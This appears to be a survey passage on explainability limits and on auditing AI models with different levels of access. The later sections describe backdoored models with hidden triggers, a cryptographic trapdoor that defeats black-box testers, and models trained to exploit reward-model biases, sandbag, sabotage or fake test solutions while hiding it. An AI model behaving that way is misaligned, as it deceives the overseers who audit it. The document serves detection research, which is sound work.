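Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove results specifically about features with two values in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, which compares Shapley values with logical rules. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. Such a set is like an anchor with a precision of 1 from which no word can be removed without losing the guarantee.

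One of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples is a function of four yes-or-no features, defined by a table of its 16 outputs. For the input 0, 0, 1, 1, the output is 0. The values of the first and second features are enough to guarantee this output, and so are those of the second and fourth. These are the only two minimal sets, and the third feature is in neither, so it is irrelevant. But its Shapley value, calculated from the table, is 0.083, while the fourth feature's is exactly 0. Someone who used these values to decide which features to examine would look at the third and skip the fourth, even though only the fourth is relevant. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three.

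They overstate the result when they call it decisive evidence against Shapley values. The third feature does change the function's output for some other inputs, and Shapley values average over those inputs, so a value above zero is a correct answer to a different question. The theorem also doesn't establish how often trained models behave this way. It does show that a Shapley value of zero can't be taken to mean that a feature played no part. The calculation uses the complete table of outputs, so the loss again comes from compressing that table into one number per feature.

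*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) measures how much we lose by giving each feature one number, adding up the errors over every subset of the features. Take the spam filter that returns 1 only if a message contains "claim", "your" and "prize". Its Shapley values of 1/3 predict 1/3 for each of the three one-word texts and 2/3 for each of the three two-word texts. The filter returns 0 for all six, so the errors add up to 3. If we instead give 1 to the group of three words and nothing to the single words, there is no error.

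Weiqiu You and colleagues considered functions with two such groups that share some features. They proved that any single-feature scores must have some total error, and found in their calculations that the minimum error grows exponentially with the number of features. Scores for groups can always reach zero error, and a function that is a sum of *m* such products needs at most *m* groups. This favors explanations that report phrases or word pairs, but finding the right groups still takes queries.

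### The cost of a guaranteed answer

In complexity theory, a certificate is a set of features whose values guarantee a prediction regardless of the values of the other features. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) studies how many queries it takes to find a small certificate for a black box with yes-or-no features, and presents this as an abstract version of the problem that anchors address.

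The number of queries needed can be surprisingly low. Suppose one unknown word out of 50,000 makes a filter block any message that contains it. Testing the words one at a time could take 50,000 queries. But if we put 25,000 of them in one message, the filter's output shows which half of the vocabulary contains the trigger, and 16 rounds of halving are enough to find it. This is why such bounds on the number of queries depend on the logarithm of the number of features.

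The halving trick requires a monotone function, meaning that adding a word can change the answer from "allow" to "block" but never back. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (2022) gives the earlier bounds for certificates of size *C* among *n* features. Any algorithm needs at least on the order of *C* log *n* queries in the worst case, and an earlier algorithm needed at most on the order of *C*⁸ log *n*. For three words out of 50,000, the bounds are about 47 and 102,000 queries, ignoring constant factors.

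Sentiment isn't monotone, because adding "good" can make a text positive and then adding "not" can make it negative again. A real classifier might also respond strangely to a message with 25,000 extra words. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) offers an algorithm for black-box models that allows a small rate of exceptions, as anchors do, and has guarantees on both the length and the precision of its explanations. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features, the size of the certificates and the accuracy required. This can still require many queries, but far fewer than trying all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features.

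These algorithms choose their own queries, and checking explanations can be much harder for people who can't. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, imagine job applicants who pool the decisions and explanations a company gave them to find out whether the explanations are made up. Each explanation is meant to describe the model within some region around one applicant, so the group can only check it against other applicants in the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people in the smallest region. If that region covers one person in a million, the group needs on the order of a million cases or more.

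The region a local explanation covers can easily be very small. In a simple example with *d* features, a linear explanation provably must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 features, that is about one case in 1.2 billion.

The applicants have too few cases because they can't send the model an altered application and see what happens. An auditor with ordinary black-box access can do this, and can therefore generate cases near the one in question. The theorem assumes at least one continuous feature and doesn't cover SHAP, so it applies to word-based explanations only by analogy.

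### Models with a hidden context

The theorems so far assume a model that is not designed to hide its behaviour. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers models whose behaviour depends on a hidden context. Such a model behaves badly when the input belongs to a trigger set and otherwise gives exactly the same outputs as a safe model. Triggers make up a share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs in real use.

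This can happen without anyone intending it. Srivastava's examples include a language model that is tested on few toxic prompts but has some users who write mostly toxic ones, and a self-driving car that engineers rarely test in snow.

**Fixed queries.** If the tester draws *m* random test inputs and estimates how much harm the model will do in use, the average error in the worse of the two cases (safe or unsafe) is at least

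(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

where *L* is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs and half of the inputs in real use, and the model always does harm on triggers and never otherwise. The true risk is then 0% if the model is safe and 50% if it isn't. With 5,000 queries, the bound is 0.125 × 0.61, or 7.6 percentage points.

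The actual error is larger than the bound suggests. In this example, a tester who sees no trigger can do no better than report a risk of about 19%. If the model is safe, that report is off by 19 points. If the model is unsafe, the tester misses every trigger 61% of the time and is then off by 31 points, so the average error is also 19 points. The error comes from making too few queries of the right kind. With 30,000 queries, the bound falls to 0.6 points.

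**Adaptive queries.** Perhaps a clever tester could do better by choosing each query in the light of earlier answers. Srivastava rules this out for one kind of trigger. A random-looking function assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and the input is a trigger if its number is below ε. Earlier answers then give no hint about where the triggers are, so every new query has the same small chance of finding one. The lower bound on the error becomes

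(εL/4) × (1 − mε)

For the same example, this is about 0.001 percentage points, because a random-looking function spreads triggers as thinly over real inputs as over test inputs, so the unsafe model does harm only about once in 10,000 uses. The proof shows that choosing test inputs cleverly doesn't help find such triggers, but it doesn't show that a clever tester would miss a large risk.

**The cryptographic argument** makes the risk large again by assuming that whoever controls the model in use has a secret key. It uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without the key. Each input has two parts, a message and a code, and the model misbehaves if applying the function to the code gives the message. The key holder can reverse the function, and so can attach a working code to every message. A tester without the key could only guess, and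 a guess at a 128-bit code would succeed about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. No tester with realistic computing power could distinguish this model from a safe one.

This loss does come from lack of access, but it requires a deliberate conspiracy and rests on standard cryptographic assumptions that nobody has proved. It also requires that the tester can't run the function forwards. Otherwise they could pick any code, compute the matching message and trigger the fault on the first try. A single input from real use would also expose the fault, because every such input carries a working code.

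**The white-box result** says that a tester who can read the model's internals can estimate the risk, given a probe that detects the hidden context from the activations. For an error of at most ε_R with probability 1 − η, it is enough to have

m ≥ 18/(γ² ε_R²) × log(12/η)

samples, where γ is the probe's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both triggers and other inputs has a γ of 0.8. Estimating the risk to within 5 points with 95% confidence then takes about 62,000 samples.

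This result depends more on knowing what the model will face in use than on seeing its weights. The white-box tester also gets samples from real use, which the black-box tester never gets, and the theorem assumes that a probe of known accuracy already exists. A black-box tester who had the same samples and could judge each output for harm could average those judgments. By the inequality that Srivastava's proof relies on, about 740 samples would be enough for the same precision.

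These are all worst-case results, and Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models have hidden contexts. Experiments that give testers different levels of access can measure how well they find planted contexts in practice.

### One ranking for many models

The last theorem is easy to mistake for a limit on explaining a black box. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask for a ranking of features with three properties:

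- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature a higher importance score than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training process might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

Researchers have proved that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. Suppose "waste" and "money" nearly always appear together in bad reviews. A classifier can learn to rely on either word, and retraining it with a different random seed may switch which one it relies on without changing its accuracy. A complete ranking must place one word above the other, say "waste" above "money". A stable ranking must keep that order for the classifier that relies on "money", which makes it unfaithful to that classifier.

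Caraker and colleagues verified this argument in the proof checker Lean. It follows almost directly from the definitions, so its importance depends on how often equally good models disagree. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their figures for how large a difference in true effects is needed to prevent this instability are less convincing. For features with a correlation of 0.9 and the same modest difference in effect, the order flips 48% of the time in one of their tables and never in another.

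"Complete" here is unrelated to the completeness that Bilodeau and colleagues require, which is about scores adding up. Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe that earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both.

The impossibility result does not apply to a single fixed model. Someone explaining their company's spam filter can compute its importance scores and rank the features by them, and the ranking will be faithful to that filter by definition. It would be a mistake to present the ranking as a fact about spam, or to expect it to stay the same after the filter is retrained. The theorem describes what is lost when one ranking has to represent many models, and reading every model's weights wouldn't prevent that loss.

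Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. They average the importance scores of about 25 separately trained models and report a tie when the difference between two features is too small to trust. They also show that any method needs at least σ²/(8Δ²) trained models to tell a real difference from a tie correctly two thirds of the time, where σ is the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between the two features' scores, and Δ is the smallest average difference worth detecting. For a σ of 0.10 and a Δ of 0.02, this lower bound is four models, while the standard statistical test they analyse needs about 143. Each "query" in this bound means training a new model, which someone who can only send texts to a finished model cannot do.

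## Hidden-behaviour audits: comparing levels of access

The most direct comparisons of audits with different levels of access come from studies of large language models. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, give investigators different tools, and see who discovers it. These studies apply to classifiers and regressors only by analogy. An investigator can ask a language model about itself or have it continue a half-written text, which may reveal the behaviour, but a sentiment classifier only returns labels and scores. In both cases, though, investigators are looking for an unknown fault among more possible inputs than they can test, and have to decide whether looking inside the model is worth the effort.

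### The case for more than queries

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue that queries can find failures but can't rule them out. The lower bounds in the previous section support this for rare triggers. The table summarises what they think further access adds, and how far each point applies to a text classifier.

| Access | What it adds | Does it apply to a text classifier? |
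|---|---|---|
| Gradients | a faster search for inputs that make the model fail | Yes, though the auditor must still test each suggested change of wording |
| Weights and activations | evidence about what information the model represents | Yes |
| Retraining | a way to bring out abilities that earlier training suppressed | Hardly, because a classifier with fixed labels has few hidden abilities |
| Training data | a way to trace faults to their source | Yes, since an auditor can count how often a word occurs with each label |
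| Code and documentation | the developers' methods, choices and earlier test results | Yes |

One of their examples is a language model that might flatter users' political views. If nobody could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than a set of test conversations. An auditor could similarly check whether an essay grader's activations reveal the student's sex. Even if they do, the grader may not use that information in the score.

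Documentation may be the easiest of these to provide. If it shows that everyone who labelled a hate-speech dataset came from one country, an auditor knows to test slang from other countries. Casper and colleagues also answer the objection that more access would leak trade secrets. Auditors could run their analyses through a remote interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or work at the company's offices under confidentiality agreements.

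In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a practising auditor replies that an audit should establish whether a system is harming people, and that finding the cause is an engineer's job. The auditor tests systems on all available historical data rather than on invented inputs, and doesn't care about a model's reasoning if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

This is a reasonable defence of audits for known harms to large groups. But historical data can't reveal a fault that nobody has triggered yet. The companies or regulators also have to supply the data, so this auditor has more than query access. Cen and Alur say black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice, but that guarantee covers only the inputs the auditor tried.

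### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditors on a model with a secret objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was first trained on fictional documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit many of these biases and to hide this.

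Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. Maxim AI's blog post *When AI Snitches* reports that those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

This is weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks, because only one team lacked it. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance of it being that team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data. Maxim AI says they succeeded by discovering the fictional documents in the training data, which doesn't require the weights.

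Even the interpretability evidence partly depended on the training data. One of the tools, a sparse autoencoder, splits a model's activations into features that people can try to name. The original autoencoder was trained on the model's own data, including the fictional documents. Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard autoencoder on their replica of the model and found a feature that was active when the model exploited the biases. In the unaltered model, this feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and they were unsure whether finding it would have helped an auditor.

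Querying the original model could also reveal information about reward-model biases. It gave such information in 11.4% of samples when asked to continue a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour. If samples were independent, 20 attempts would have had about a 91% chance of producing at least one such answer. The losing team may therefore have failed as much because of its method as because of its limited access. However, this method almost never worked on the replica.

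Language-model agents can replay the game many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the objective in 13% of runs, and in 42% when a second process combined the findings of many runs. Interpretability and training-data search were both key to winning. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be unrepresentative.

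### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on many models instead of one. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours were obvious, such as always flattering the user. Others appeared only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.

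Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or 40,000 fictional documents describing that behaviour. It was then trained not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker method (SFT) or a stronger one (KTO). The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training gave 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts without this second stage, and on about 2% after KTO.

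The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Each set of tools had 16 runs per model, or 896 in total.

Three of the black-box tools change how the agent queries the model:

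- **Text completion** has the model continue a text outside any conversation.
- **User sampling** has it write the user's next message.
- **Prefilling** lets the agent write the start of the model's answer.

Each also had a scaffolded version, in which another language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them and returned the results.

| Tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Text completion with scaffolding | 58.0% |
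| User sampling with scaffolding | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with scaffolding | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| The three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Scaffolding made such a difference partly because the agent used the plain tools badly. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never called it.

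There were five white-box tools. Two steered the model by altering its activations. The others were sparse autoencoders, a method that reads off the model's intermediate word predictions, and "activation oracles", which are models trained to describe activations in words. Their average effect depended on how the model had been trained:

| Behaviour learned from | Training against admissions | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
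|---|---|---|
| Documents | weaker | 6.7 points better |
| Documents | stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | weaker | less than 1 point apart |
| Conversations | stronger | 3.8 points worse |

Scaffolded text completion, the best black-box tool, was just as uneven. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against admitting hidden behaviour, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

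Raw white-box output was too long and noisy for the agent to use directly. For example, the autoencoder tool started with the 50 most active features at every token of 50 prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model remove features that described only grammar or formatting, then drop token positions where the remaining features had no common theme.

The filtered output could still be useful. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with scaffolded text completion and 15 with prefilling. In another case, the features correctly pointed to programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed that the model was faking solutions to pass tests.

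### Why this doesn't refute the case for access

AuditBench compared tools, and an auditor with the model's weights can use all of them. They can run scaffolded text completion first, then look inside the model if that reveals nothing. The best-performing tools require more access than an ordinary chat service provides, because the auditor has to control the raw text that the model receives.

The study also left out much of the access that Casper and colleagues want. The agent couldn't search the training data, read documentation or retrain the model. Text completion probably did so well on models trained on documents because it led them to produce text resembling those documents. If so, its success is further evidence that training data is valuable to auditors. A classifier can't write out its training data, so its auditor would have to get the data from the developer.

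The results count against assuming that an auditor with access to the weights will find more. Steering towards honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. A regulator who has a model's weights but no good way to filter the output could do a worse audit than one who spends the same time on queries. Sellers of white-box tools should also have to show that their tools beat a well-designed set of queries, not just a few improvised questions.

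For classifiers, the closest equivalent of scaffolding is a tool that writes and runs varied tests in bulk. Such a tool may help less than scaffolding did here, since testers using CheckList's templates produced far more cases but found hardly any more faults.

AuditBench's success rates are also weak evidence about false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and an agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed if the tenth was right. Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's benefits in such auditing games carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that even among models with planted biases, the information a white-box tool revealed varied with how well the model had kept its original chat quality or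 learned its task.

### Adding harmless models

Other games included harmless models, so a team could not win by accusing every model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute asked a team to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. In the first phase, the team could query the models and read their activations, but it classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the two underperformers and accused all three harmless models.

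In the second phase, the team could also retrain the models on a few correct answers. This exposed the underperformer the team had missed and raised the team's score to two out of five, still below the 2.5 that tossing coins would get on average. Retraining on a single correct answer restored the underperformers' full ability, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. The second phase also gave the team another 80 hours with the same models, so the higher score may not be due to access alone.

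Behavioural evidence was enough in an easier auditing game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and added two harmless models. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A human auditor who read the reports and some of the most suspicious transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours.

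The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but those flags got lost among thousands of other transcripts. Audits of classifiers can go wrong in the same way. If a threat detector misses five death threats in 10,000 messages, its accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points, so someone needs to read the worst errors as well as check the average.

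### A closer analogy: yes-or-no decisions

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to behave much like classifiers, answering yes or no about cases described by ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. Some models also learned to give a truthful explanation of their decisions, some a misleading one, and some none.

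An investigator based on a language model received ten random cases with the audited model's decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one tool. It then predicted the audited model's decisions on 90 other cases. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly. Relevance patching is a refined gradient method.

| Information | No explanation | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
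| Plus the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

An ordinary classifier can't explain itself, so the "no explanation" column is the relevant one. In that column, gradient methods helped, but autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps the steps of a model's calculation, did not. Zhong and colleagues found that gradient scores tracked whether a field affected the decision. Scores from several of the other tools depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the rule used it. This agrees with the planted-shortcut experiments, in which the right gradient formula found nearly every planted word in BERT.

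Relevance patching was better at identifying the fields than at predicting decisions. It raised the investigator's score for naming the fields in the rule from 61.6 to 78.4. But even when the investigator knew that horsepower mattered, it still had to guess the cut-off from the examples.

With only three decisions to study, relevance patching raised accuracy by about ten points on models that gave no explanation or a misleading one. The gain shrank as the number of examples grew. For this kind of task, white-box access can therefore partly make up for a shortage of queries.

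But the investigator couldn't choose its own queries, whereas someone with black-box access to a real classifier can. Changing each of the ten fields in turn takes 11 queries, including the original, and shows which of those changes alter the decision. This method could miss a numerical field if the change didn't cross the cut-off, or two fields that matter only together. A fair test of white-box access would compare it with queries chosen this way, and the gradient methods' lead might then be smaller.
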